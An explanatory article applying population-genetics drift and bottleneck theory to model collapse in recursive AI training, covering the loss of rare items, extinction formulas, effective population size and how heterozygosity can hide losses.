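# Genetic drift and bottlenecks as a model of diversity loss in AI training, and whether average benchmark scores can reveal it

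## What recursive training is, and the genetic terms used to describe it

Recursive training is the training of a machine-learning model, wholly or partly, on data that earlier models produced. When developers do this repeatedly, the words, facts and types of case that were rare in the original data tend to drop out of the models' output first. Population geneticists have studied a similar loss for about a century in small populations of plants and animals, where rare gene variants disappear by chance. Developers usually judge a new model by its average score over a test set, which weights every item equally. Groups of people, languages or cases that are rare in the data are often rare in the test too. Can a model's average score rise while the model loses information about one of these groups, and would anyone notice?

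### Sample, fit, repeat

In recursive training, a developer samples data from an existing model, fits a new model to that sample, and then repeats the procedure with the new model as the source. One round of sampling and fitting is called a generation, and a chain of models made this way is called a lineage.

Suppose a model that writes bread recipes is trained on 1,000 recipes by human cooks. Most are for wheat loaves, and two are for injera, the sour flatbread that Ethiopian and Eritrean cooks make from a grain called teff. The model learns these proportions perfectly, and the developer has it write 1,000 new recipes. On average two of them will be for injera, but the number varies by chance. If it rises to four, a second model trained on that batch is about as likely as not to write four or more, and the number can still fall in later batches. About one time in seven, though, the first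 batch will have no injera recipes. A second model trained on that batch then has no injera recipes to learn from, and neither does any later model in the lineage, unless someone adds human recipes again.

### The genetic vocabulary

If ten mice live on an island and each carries two copies of a gene that affects coat colour, the population holds twenty copies. The gene has four variants, which geneticists call alleles. Twelve copies are allele A, six are B, one is C and one is D. The next generation inherits a random draw from these copies. If the one mouse that carries D leaves no young, D disappears, even if it did the mouse no harm. Geneticists call this random change drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares it to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages with nothing selecting against them. Selection, by contrast, is systematic. If owls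 catch more of the pale mice, the alleles for pale coats decline as a result. A bottleneck is a generation, or a few, in which very little is passed on. If a storm kills all but two of the mice, only four gene copies remain, and C and D are probably not among them.

Geneticists measure the variety in such a population in more than one way. Richness is the number of different alleles present, however rare, which here is four. Heterozygosity is the probability that two random draws from the gene copies differ. With $p_i$ for the frequency of allele $i$,

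$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

For the mice, heterozygosity is $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.545$. If D disappears and B gains a copy in its place, richness drops from four to three and heterozygosity from 0.545 to 0.515.

Each term has a counterpart in recursive training.

| Genetic term | Among the mice | In recursive training |
|---|---|---|
| Allele | One of the four coat-colour variants | An item: anything a model can produce with some probability, such as a word, a fact or a type of case |
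| Drift | D disappears because its carrier happens to leave no young | Item frequencies change because each training set is a finite sample of the last model's output |
| Selection | Owls catch more pale mice | Item frequencies change because a filter or a sampling rule favours some items |
| Bottleneck | Two mice survive a storm | A generation, or a few, with a very small sample |
| Richness | Four alleles | The number of different items the model can still produce |
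| Heterozygosity | 0.545 | The probability that two random outputs are different items |

The tail consists of the many low-frequency items in the original data. Injera is in the tail of the bread recipes, and C and D are in the tail of the mouse population.

In the simplest case, recursive training is exactly the Wright-Fisher process, the standard mathematical model of drift. Gilestro shows this for a learner that draws a sample from its parent and adopts the observed frequencies as its own, and credits earlier researchers, some of them working before deep learning, with recognizing the equivalence. The population here is the training sample, and its individuals are the sampled outputs. A lineage with one model per generation can therefore have a very large population if each model trains on billions of samples. Trained neural networks copy less faithfully than this learner does, so for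 them drift is a baseline for comparison.

### The study that made "model collapse" widely known

The most common name for this loss, model collapse, comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). They defined it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variation.

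Shumailov and colleagues attributed the process to errors that compound from one generation to the next. The main one, they considered, is statistical approximation error, which arises because samples are finite and would disappear with infinitely many of them. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data accurately, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, such as biases in the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Only the statistical error is drift in the geneticist's sense. Setting the other two errors aside, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a lineage without fresh data must eventually produce only one item.

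Their experiment with language models used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity on the test text from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block for another 64, and collected the continuations into an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They ran the full sequence five times.

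When no original data was kept, the models lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's wording. This must mean a rise of 20 to 28 points from the starting perplexity of 34, since a perplexity of 20 would have been an improvement. Later models increasingly produced text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled perplexity compared with the original.

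In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly. This was early evidence that keeping some real data slows the loss, but these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data.

Shumailov and colleagues used a model that was tiny by current standards, and they only fine-tuned it, meaning they gave further training to an existing model. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random, so the procedure favoured common items from the start and mixed selection with drift. The most important point for the question about small groups is their remark in the discussion that low-probability events "are often relevant to marginalized groups". That is a plausible inference from the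 theory, but the perplexity results cannot confirm it because they average over the whole test text.

### How much model output enters training data now

Model output reaches new models by two routes: developers collect it from the web without necessarily wanting it, and they generate it on purpose.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive by publication date and ran an AI-text detector on them. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the human-written sites were, although both similarity scores were low (0.070 against 0.053, where identical texts would score 1). They found no statistically significant link between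 the spread of AI text and a decline in factual accuracy or stylistic variety.

Crawlers collect old pages as well as new ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of all crawlable pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, using a sample of 5.1 million pages and correcting for detector errors. The share was about 24% in August 2026. It had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The second figure pools all other languages, so it can't be used to estimate the share for any particular small language.

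A Pew Research Center survey, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. A month's difference cannot explain the gap between this 10% and the other team's 33%. Pew reported the raw share that one detector flagged, without correcting for text the detector missed, and the two teams selected their pages differently. The corrected estimate is probably closer to the true share, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the method. Both teams counted a page in full even if a person wrote it and a model polished it, so neither figure measures the share of web text that a model wrote from scratch.

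Deliberate use is easier to establish, because developers disclose it. The European Union requires a public summary of training data, and the template has a place for synthetic (model-generated) data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for GPT-5.5, which makes the two models parent and child in a lineage. It also lists text from Common Crawl, the web archive that Pew and Visokay and colleagues sampled, so GPT-5.5 may have received model output both deliberately and through web text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports synthetic data that came partly from the company's own unreleased models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists AI-generated data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what share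 of their training data is synthetic.

Developers of open models publish more detail. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the technical report on a model trained on 20 trillion tokens. In the first phase, which covered about three quarters of the training, synthetic web text made up 32.7% of the data, and synthetic question-and-answer data and similar material made up another 14.7%, for a total of about 47%. Other companies' models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, generated some of NVIDIA's synthetic data, so a lineage can cross from one company to another. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a 20-trillion-token mixture for which a contractor generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, or about 40% of the mixture if all of them were used. *It's All Training* (2026) introduced SYNTH, an entirely synthetic training corpus.

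These loops differ from the one in the 2024 experiment. Most of the synthetic text for Trinity Large consists of rephrased web pages. The contractor chose high-quality human-written documents and had a model rewrite them, for instance as questions and answers. A rare fact can survive this process if its source document is selected and the rewriting model keeps it. Its survival depends less on chance and more on the choice of documents than it would in free sampling.

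Adding synthetic data has also tended to raise average scores, which is a large part of why developers do it. When NVIDIA added synthetic exercises modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks, accuracy on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%. In *It's All Training*, a 600-million-parameter model trained on web data trailed the same model trained on SYNTH by double digits, even after further training. A developer who looked only at these scores would conclude that recursive training improves models. That may be true for most users, but the scores don't show what happened in the tail.

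### Rarer, vanished, or worse for a group

"The model has lost something" can mean three things, and the bread recipes help to keep them apart.

An item can become rarer without disappearing. If injera falls from two recipes in 1,000 to one in 5,000, the model will hardly ever suggest it unprompted, but a cook who asks for it by name may still get a good recipe. Heterozygosity would barely change, and richness would not change at all.

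An item can vanish, so that no amount of sampling brings it back and a request for it by name returns a different item. A count of zero makes this loss clear in the mouse population, but it is often harder to detect in a neural network. Gilestro found that some networks assigned a little probability to items absent from their training data, so counting the surviving items overstated how much the networks had kept. A network can also retain every item but in the wrong proportions.

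A model can also perform worse on a group than its predecessor did, even if it produces that group's items just as often. For example, it may produce as many injera recipes as before but get the fermentation time wrong in all of them, because of a change in training unrelated to sampling. Conversely, an item can disappear without changing any score, including the group's own, if no test question covers it.

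## How repeated sampling removes rare items

The Wright-Fisher process, which dates from the early 1930s, is the simplest form of the sample-and-fit loop. In each generation, the developer draws $n$ samples from the current model and uses the observed frequencies as the next model's probabilities. The sample size stays the same, no item has an advantage over any other, and no outside data enters, so any change in the frequencies comes from finite sampling alone.

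### One generation

Take an item with probability $p$. Each of the $n$ samples is that item with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the number of copies in the sample follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and variance $np(1-p)$. The item's frequency in the next model, $p'$, is the number of copies divided by $n$. Dividing the mean by $n$ and the variance by $n^2$ gives

$$E[p'] = p, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p') = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

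On average, then, the frequency doesn't change. Sampling does not push rare items down, and a rare item is roughly as likely to gain copies as to lose them. Rare items disappear because their counts fluctuate and because a count of zero is permanent. The chance of reaching zero in a single generation is the chance that all $n$ draws miss the item:

$$P(\text{lost}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

In $e^{-np}$, $np$ is the expected number of copies in the sample. For the two injera recipes among 1,000 bread recipes, $np$ is 2, so the chance that the sample contains neither is about $e^{-2}$, which is roughly 0.135, or one in seven.

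Heterozygosity also falls, and a short argument gives the rate. Drawing two outputs from the new model amounts to picking two of its $n$ training samples at random, with the possibility of picking the same one twice. That happens with probability $1/n$, and the two outputs then match. Otherwise the outputs come from two separate draws from the old model, and these differ with probability $H$. Expected heterozygosity therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ in each generation, and after $t$ generations

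$$E[H_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t H_0 .$$

Gilestro checked this formula by simulation and matched it to within 0.5%.

Heterozygosity and rare items can disappear at very different rates, because the loss of heterozygosity depends on the sample size $n$, while an item's survival depends on its expected count $np$. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 samples per generation, and one item has a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The item disappears in the first generation with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.37, and within ten generations with probability about 0.84. Over the same ten generations, expected heterozygosity falls by only 0.1%. A developer who monitored only heterozygosity would therefore see almost no change while most items this rare vanished. A bottleneck makes this difference larger.

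Genetics texts usually write these formulas with $2N$ where this account has $n$. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010), a paper on chains of learners that teach one another, explains the convention. $N$ is the number of individuals, and in most animals each individual carries two copies of a gene, so the next generation is a sample of $2N$ gene copies and the variance is $p(1-p)/2N$. For the ten mice, $N$ is 10 and $n$ is 20. Training samples don't come in pairs, so $n$ replaces $2N$, a switch Crutchfield and Whalen also make when they move from genetics to learning. Anyone who takes a formula from a genetics text and enters the number of training samples as $N$ will get waiting times that are twice the correct length.

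### Many generations

The probability of losing an item over several generations follows from the fate of its individual copies. In a large sample, each copy of a rare item leaves a random number of copies in the next sample, with a mean of one. The number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events, so a copy leaves no successors with probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the line of descent from one copy has died out within $t$ generations. For it to die out within $t+1$ generations, every line that starts from one of the copy's successors must die out within $t$, which gives

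$$q_{t+1} = e^{-(1-q_t)}, \qquad q_0 = 0 .$$

The first five values of $q_t$ are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, and the tenth is 0.84. An item that starts with $c$ copies disappears only if all $c$ lines die out, which has probability $q_t^{\,c}$.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved bounds using an equivalent recursion that applies the function $g(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$ repeatedly, starting from infinity. If $g_t$ is the result after $t$ applications, an item with $c$ copies in the original corpus has disappeared by generation $t$ with probability close to $e^{-c g_t}$. They also showed that $g_t$ always lies between $1/t$ and $3/t$, so the time it takes to lose an item is roughly proportional to $c$.

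A simpler formula comes from Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*. For a rare item, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the variance per generation is about $p/n$. They treated the item's frequency as a quantity that moves continuously and at random with this variance, and that stops for good if it reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller solved this kind of process in 1951, and his solution gives the extinction law

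$$P(\text{lost by generation } t) = e^{-2np/t}.$$

For the item with one expected copy, the extinction law gives a loss probability of 0.82 after ten generations, close to the 0.84 from direct iteration. After one generation it gives 0.14, but the true figure is 0.37. The law is inaccurate at the start because it treats the item's count as changing continuously, while the real count changes in whole copies and can drop from one to none in a single generation. The error shrinks over later generations. For small $x$, $1 - e^{-x}$ is close to $x - x^2/2$, so $g_t$ approaches $2/t$, which is the factor in the extinction law and lies within the bounds that Suresh and colleagues proved.

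### The number of copies decides

Neither method requires the corpus size once the number of copies is known. The figures below come from direct iteration and hold for any large sample.

| Expected copies per sample | Typical change in frequency per generation | Chance of loss in one generation | Chance of loss within ten generations | Generations until loss is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
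| 1 | 100% | 37% | 84% | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 14% | 71% | 5 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.005% | 18% | 27 |
| 100 | 10% | practically zero | about 3 in 100 million | about 290 |
| 1,000 | 3% | practically zero | practically zero | about 2,900 |

In a corpus of ten million samples, an item with the same frequency of 1 in 10,000 has 1,000 copies. Its count typically changes by about 32 copies per generation (the square root of 1,000), or about 3%. With a new generation every month, it would take more than two centuries for the chance of losing the item to reach 50%.

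Suresh and colleagues concluded from results like these that it may take a very large number of generations before models lose relatively frequent words and phrases. This holds if the models copy frequencies accurately. Rare words can still disappear quickly, because many of them have only a handful of copies however large the corpus is. In the same paper, the researchers give a formula for the expected number of different words left after $t$ generations, which adds up each word's chance of survival. They tested it on WikiText-2, the Wikipedia collection that Shumailov and colleagues also used, generating a million tokens in each generation. The theory strictly covers only models that draw each word independently of the ones before it, but the bounds also held closely for simple models that take preceding words into account, including models of 16-word sequences.

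A word can also be common in the whole corpus but rare in a particular context. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a language model that learns separate next-word probabilities for each context, meaning each possible sequence of preceding words. In this model, $n$ is the number of training samples that share one context, not the size of the corpus. When there are many contexts, $n$ can be fairly small for each, so a context can lose rare words quickly. For example, "teff" might occur thousands of times in a large corpus but only twice as the answer to a question about how to make injera. If the model doesn't connect that question with other mentions of teff, whether the answer survives depends on those two copies. Neural networks generalise between similar contexts, so counting each context separately probably overstates the risk for them.

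### What remains at the end

If a lineage runs for long enough with no outside data, it ends with a single item. The probability that any given item is the survivor equals its original frequency, $p$. Seddik and colleagues proved this from the fact that an item's expected frequency never changes. The item's final frequency is either 1 or 0, so its expected final frequency is the probability that it survives, which must equal $p$. An item with an original frequency of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of replacing all the others, without any advantage over them.

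Seddik and colleagues call this end point total collapse. If $s$ is the number of items in the original distribution and $T$ is the generation in which total collapse occurs, they showed that

$$1 + \frac{H_0}{1 - 1/s}(n-1) \;\le\; E[T] \;\le\; 1 + H_0\, n(n-1).$$

The lower bound grows in proportion to $n$ and the upper bound in proportion to $n^2$. For a diverse distribution and 10,000 samples per generation, the bounds are about 10,000 and 100 million generations. In the researchers' simulations, the average time grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and they suspected the upper bound was much too high.

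An older result from genetics supports that suspicion. In the 1960s, Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta worked out the average time that an allele takes to spread through a whole population, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. In the notation used here, Crutchfield and Whalen give it as $-2n(1-p)\ln(1-p)/p$. Weighting each item's time by the probability $p$ that it is the survivor gives an approximate average time to total collapse:

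$$E[T] \approx -2n \sum_i (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i).$$

When every item is rare, the sum is close to 1, so the average time is close to $2n$ generations. For the ten mice, the formula gives about 28 generations, and the bounds from Seddik and colleagues are 15 and 208.

With 10,000 samples per generation, total collapse takes about 20,000 generations on average. By Kimura and Ohta's formula for disappearance, an item with a single copy disappears in about 18 generations on average, and half of such items are gone within two. The average is much longer than the typical time because a few items gain copies by chance and last for hundreds of generations. No one is likely to run a lineage for 20,000 generations, so total collapse is mainly a mathematical limit, and the practical concern is the loss of rare items.

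Models that use context can also reach an end point where more than one item remains. Crutchfield and Whalen give the example of a source that strictly alternates between two symbols (0101...). A learner trained on a long enough string from this source recovers the same rule, and so does the next learner. Both symbols keep a frequency of one half, but there is no variation left for sampling to act on. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) describes similar end states for models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. If every word sequence has only one possible continuation, each new model reproduces the last one exactly. A lineage of language models could therefore end in a repeated phrase, with several words still in use and heterozygosity well above zero.

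### A test with a small neural network

The formulas so far describe a learner that copies frequencies exactly. Benati and colleagues tested whether they also predict when a neural network lineage first loses something. They derived the distribution of the first extinction, the generation in which any one of the items disappears. Treating the items as independent, the probability that all of them survive to generation $t$ is the product of their separate survival probabilities:

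$$P(\text{no extinction by } t) = \prod_i \left(1 - e^{-2np_i/t}\right).$$

The items' frequencies must add up to 1, so the items are not truly independent. But the researchers proved that the formula's average time equals a known exact result for the continuous version of the Wright-Fisher process. For 30 items, the older result requires summing about a billion terms, one for every possible subset of items, while the new formula needs only 30.

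In 1,000 simulations of plain repeated sampling, with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first extinction came after 45.6 generations on average. The formula predicted 46.4. It predicted the full distribution of first-extinction times less accurately when there were fewer than 200 samples per generation or only three or four items.

For the network test, the researchers used a 30-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units to predict the next state from the true sequence. They then retrained it on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples in each generation, until one state disappeared from its long-run output. They repeated this procedure with 100 random seeds. The first extinction came after 310.54 generations on average, for a total of 31,054 training runs. The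 observed and predicted distributions of the extinction time differed by at most 6 percentage points, well within what chance would produce. Smaller experiments with 20,000 and 50,000 samples per generation also agreed with the prediction.

This is good evidence that drift can account for the first loss in a trained network, because the formula has no adjustable parameters. With only 100 lineages, though, the statistical test could have missed a moderate mismatch. The task was also unusually favourable to the theory, since a network with 30 possible inputs and 100,000 samples can learn the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Benati and colleagues write at one point that their law predicts the loss of rare events regardless of the model used, but one small network cannot establish that. They list larger datasets and language models as future work.

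The experiment also shows that the time to the first loss depends strongly on the rarest item. If the 30 states had been equally common, the formula would give a first extinction at about 3,640 generations. Their frequencies were unequal, and the first state disappeared in less than a tenth of that time.

### Replacing only part of the corpus

Developers don't usually throw away all their old data when they train a new model. Riis worked out what happens when each generation replaces only a fraction $\alpha$ of a corpus of $n$ tokens with model output. In the detailed version of the theorem, chance decides which old tokens to keep, and the model fills the remaining places by drawing from the current frequencies. The expected frequency of an item still doesn't change, and its variance for large $n$ is

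$$\mathrm{Var}(p') \approx \alpha(2-\alpha)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The new tokens contribute $\alpha$ to the first factor. Choosing which old tokens to keep adds $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, because an item can also lose copies by chance in that step.

Geneticists summarise such cases by the effective population size, the size of an ideal population that would lose heterozygosity at the same rate. Here it is $n/[\alpha(2-\alpha)]$. Riis has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator because the convention is to count individuals, each with two gene copies. Replacing half the corpus in each generation gives an effective size of $1.33n$. Replacing a quarter gives $2.29n$, so keeping three quarters of the old text slows the loss by a factor of only about 2.3. An item with a single copy disappears in one generation with probability $\alpha e^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.37 for full replacement, 0.30 for half and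 0.19 for a quarter.

For every $\alpha$ above zero, an item with $k$ copies is eventually lost with probability $1 - k/n$, by the same argument that gave the chance of being the sole survivor. Partial replacement delays the loss but doesn't make it less likely, because the original text still gradually disappears from the corpus and nobody adds more.

The main text of the paper states the theorem with a smaller variance, $\alpha^2 p(1-p)/n$, because it describes a different procedure from the detailed version. In the main text, the model generates a full batch of $n$ tokens, and the new frequencies are a weighted average of the batch and the old corpus. The old corpus keeps its exact frequencies, so it adds no noise. This version has a third of the detailed version's variance when half the corpus is replaced, and a seventh when a quarter is replaced. Unless $\alpha$ is 1, no item ever disappears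 completely, because part of its old frequency always carries over. The detailed version better describes a corpus of fixed size from which someone actually deletes text.

Riis also ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and the works of Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. The results after 12 generations were as follows.

| Corpus | Words kept, a quarter replaced each time | Words kept, half replaced | Words kept, all replaced | Three-word sequences kept, all replaced |
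|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 86.0% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| Austen | 84.7% | 81.9% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 82.5% | 80.8% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

With full replacement, more than half of each author's vocabulary disappeared. The Doyle corpus has about 4 million words, eleven times as many as the Darwin corpus, but kept only a slightly larger share of its vocabulary. This is expected if a word's survival depends on its number of copies, because a longer text repeats its common words more often but also adds new rare ones. Three-word sequences disappeared faster than single words, and a sequence can never occur more often than its rarest word.

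The results for partial replacement don't fit the detailed theorem. The theorem implies that a word with one copy has a 73% chance of disappearing within 12 generations when the loop replaces a quarter of the text, 83% when it replaces half, and 86% when it replaces everything. Replacing half should therefore have been nearly as destructive as replacing everything, but it did far less damage in the experiment. This is probably because the loop kept the same block of human text each time, whereas the theorem assumes a fresh random selection. Part of the human text would then have stayed in the corpus permanently, and the experiment would show the benefit of keeping that text more than the effect of slower replacement.

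Drift removes unwanted items as readily as valuable ones. When Riis added rare spelling variants to the Austen corpus, the loop gradually removed them and the standard spellings became more common, but the loop also removed legitimate rare words.

Seddik and colleagues studied what happens when each model trains on the output of several recent models instead of only the last one. In simulations with ten samples per generation, training on more of the recent models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it.

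### How researchers found the link several times over

The connection between drift and learning from samples is older than large language models. Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths published it in *Words as alleles* (2010), a study of how languages change. They considered a chain of people who each learn how often to use different forms of a word by listening to the previous person. The learners were Bayesian, meaning they combined what they heard with prior expectations. Reali and Griffiths proved that the frequencies of the forms change just as allele frequencies do in the Wright-Fisher model. Drift alone could reproduce several known patterns in language, including the relationship between a word's frequency and its chance of dying out.

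Crutchfield and Whalen reached the same starting point in the same year from physics and computer science. Each of their learners infers a model from a teacher's output, uses it to generate new output and passes that output to a student, as in the children's game of Telephone. Recursive training follows the same loop. The learners' models can represent order and memory as well as frequencies. The journal version of *Structural Drift* appeared in 2012, more than a decade before model collapse became widely discussed.

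Much of the theory of model collapse then developed without this work. Seddik and colleagues derived the decay of $(1-1/n)^t$ in 2024 directly from the binomial distribution, and they cite no population genetics. Suresh and colleagues don't cite any either, and they found it surprising that the exact rate of collapse was unknown even for the simplest distributions. By then, geneticists had known formulas for the average time to loss and to takeover for half a century.

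Other researchers made the connection explicitly. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applied the genetics of quantitative traits, which vary by degree, such as height, to image generators trained on their own output. Benati and colleagues linked their extinction law to the Wright-Fisher process in 2025, and Riis equated words with alleles and the corpus with the gene pool in 2026. Later that year, Gilestro counted these three papers and the one by Crutchfield and Whalen as independent discoveries of the same rule, but left out Reali and Griffiths, whose result came first.

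## How one small generation removes variants while heterozygosity barely moves

The lineages described so far had the same sample size in every generation. If one generation is a bottleneck of a thousand samples, heterozygosity hardly changes, but more than a third of the items can disappear.

### Counting what a bottleneck removes

Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, compared the effect of a bottleneck on the two measures. If a population shrinks to $N$ individuals for one generation, only $2N$ gene copies remain, and heterozygosity falls on average by a fraction $1/(2N)$. The expected number of alleles left is

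$$E[A'] = A - \sum_{i=1}^{A} (1-p_i)^{2N},$$

where $A$ is the number of alleles before the bottleneck. Each term in the sum is the probability that all $2N$ draws miss one particular allele, so the sum is the expected number of alleles lost. For training data, $n$ again replaces $2N$.

Suppose a storm kills all but two of the ten mice, and the survivors' four gene copies are random draws. Allele A has a 3% chance of disappearing, B has a 24% chance, and C and D each have an 81% chance. The expected number of alleles falls from 4 to 2.1, a loss of 47%. Heterozygosity falls by 25%, from 0.545 to 0.409.

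A population that shrinks to two individuals loses a quarter of its heterozygosity on average, regardless of how many alleles it had or how common each was. The number of alleles it loses does depend on their frequencies, and most of those lost are rare. Rare alleles add little to heterozygosity, which equals $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$. An allele with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 contributes less than 0.001 to that sum, but it adds one to richness, the number of distinct alleles, just as the most common allele does.

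### Penguins, guanacos and fish

Allendorf and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bottleneck in Magellanic penguins. Earlier researchers had found 45 alleles of one immune-system gene in 50 breeding pairs. If only two birds survived, they would keep 75% of the heterozygosity on average but carry at most four of the 45 alleles.

A less extreme case is a herd of guanacos, wild relatives of the llama, on Staats Island. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* simulates the herd's founding by 15 animals, using allele frequencies measured in Patagonia. The average number of alleles per gene location fell by 29%, from 12.8 to 9.1, but heterozygosity fell by only 3.5%, from 0.84 to 0.81. A second bottleneck about two decades later cut the average number of alleles to 6.6 but had no immediate effect on heterozygosity.

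The figures for Baltic herring are more striking but less certain. The stock fell from about 31 billion fish in 1974 to 9 billion in 2021. Allendorf and colleagues calculated that such a decline would lower heterozygosity from 0.997 to 0.989 and the expected number of alleles per gene from about 5,500 to 1,700, a loss of about 70%. Nobody counted these alleles, and the calculation applies to populations in which new mutations exactly balance the losses from drift, a state that takes about 10 million generations to reach. The researchers acknowledge that recent losses are probably smaller, so their statement that most of the alleles "have been lost" is too strong.

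The tiny change in heterozygosity also depends on the effective population size assumed for the herring, which the researchers set at 0.024 times the number of fish. That ratio is the mean for marine fishes in an earlier review, whose median is about 90 times lower. With the median, the same formula gives a heterozygosity of 0.77 before the decline and 0.49 after it.

The best evidence from real populations comes from Pinsky and Palumbi's (2014) *Meta-analysis reveals lower genetic diversity in overfished populations*. They compared 32 overfished species with 108 related species not known to be overfished, using data on 11,049 gene locations. After they adjusted for body size, latitude and other factors, the overfished populations had about 12% fewer alleles and about 2% lower heterozygosity. These are differences between populations at one time, so they show a loss only if the related species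 are a good guide to the overfished populations' earlier diversity.

The result for alleles is more reliable than the one for heterozygosity. It held whichever family of fish Pinsky and Palumbi left out, whereas the difference in heterozygosity disappeared when they left out one family of flatfish. The measured loss of alleles is probably also an underestimate, because they standardised their counts to samples of 50 fish, which miss most rare alleles. Their simulations suggested that the true loss of rare alleles was two or three times as large.

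A loss of rare alleles may do little harm at first. Allendorf and colleagues give the example of a gene that affects how long captive birds awaiting release can fly. One population has two common alleles, worth 1.0 and 1.1 units of endurance. Another has almost only the 1.0 allele, but 1% of its gene copies are an allele worth 1.2. After release, natural selection improves the first population faster because its heterozygosity is higher. The second can eventually fly for longer, provided drift doesn't remove its rare allele first. Heterozygosity therefore predicts how fast a population can adapt in the short term, while the alleles present limit how far it can adapt in the long term. Similarly, later training should be able to make a rare item more common in a lineage of models if the item is still there, but a missing item would have to come from outside.

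### Effective population size

Effective population size is the size of an ideal population that would lose heterozygosity at the same rate as the real one. It can also summarise a history in which the sample size varies. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the concept in 1931.

The calculation starts from the heterozygosity formula. If the generations have $n_1, n_2, \ldots, n_t$ samples, the fraction of heterozygosity left after all of them is

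$$\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n_i}\right) \approx 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{n_i}$$

as long as the total loss is small. An ideal lineage with $n_e$ samples in every generation would keep about $1 - t/n_e$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_e = \frac{t}{\sum_i 1/n_i},$$

which is the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. Small generations dominate it because they have the largest values of $1/n_i$.

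Suppose a developer runs a lineage for ten generations, nine with 1,000,000 samples and one with 1,000. The reciprocals of the ten sizes add up to 0.001009, so the effective size is $10/0.001009$, or about 9,900, compared with an ordinary average of about 900,000. Expected heterozygosity falls by only 0.1% over the ten generations, and almost all of that loss happens in the 1,000-sample generation.

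An item with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about 1,000 copies in each large generation, so it is almost certain to survive. In the small generation it has one expected copy, and the probability that it disappears is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If the original data consisted of 1,000 items, each this common, about 370 of them would disappear in that generation.

### Equal effective size, unequal losses

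A lineage that uses 9,900 samples in every generation has the same effective size as this one and loses the same 0.1% of heterozygosity, but it keeps more of the rare items. In the steady lineage, an item with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 starts with about ten expected copies and has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations, compared with 37% in the lineage with the bottleneck. Of the 1,000 equally common items, the steady lineage would keep about 820 and the one with the bottleneck about 630.

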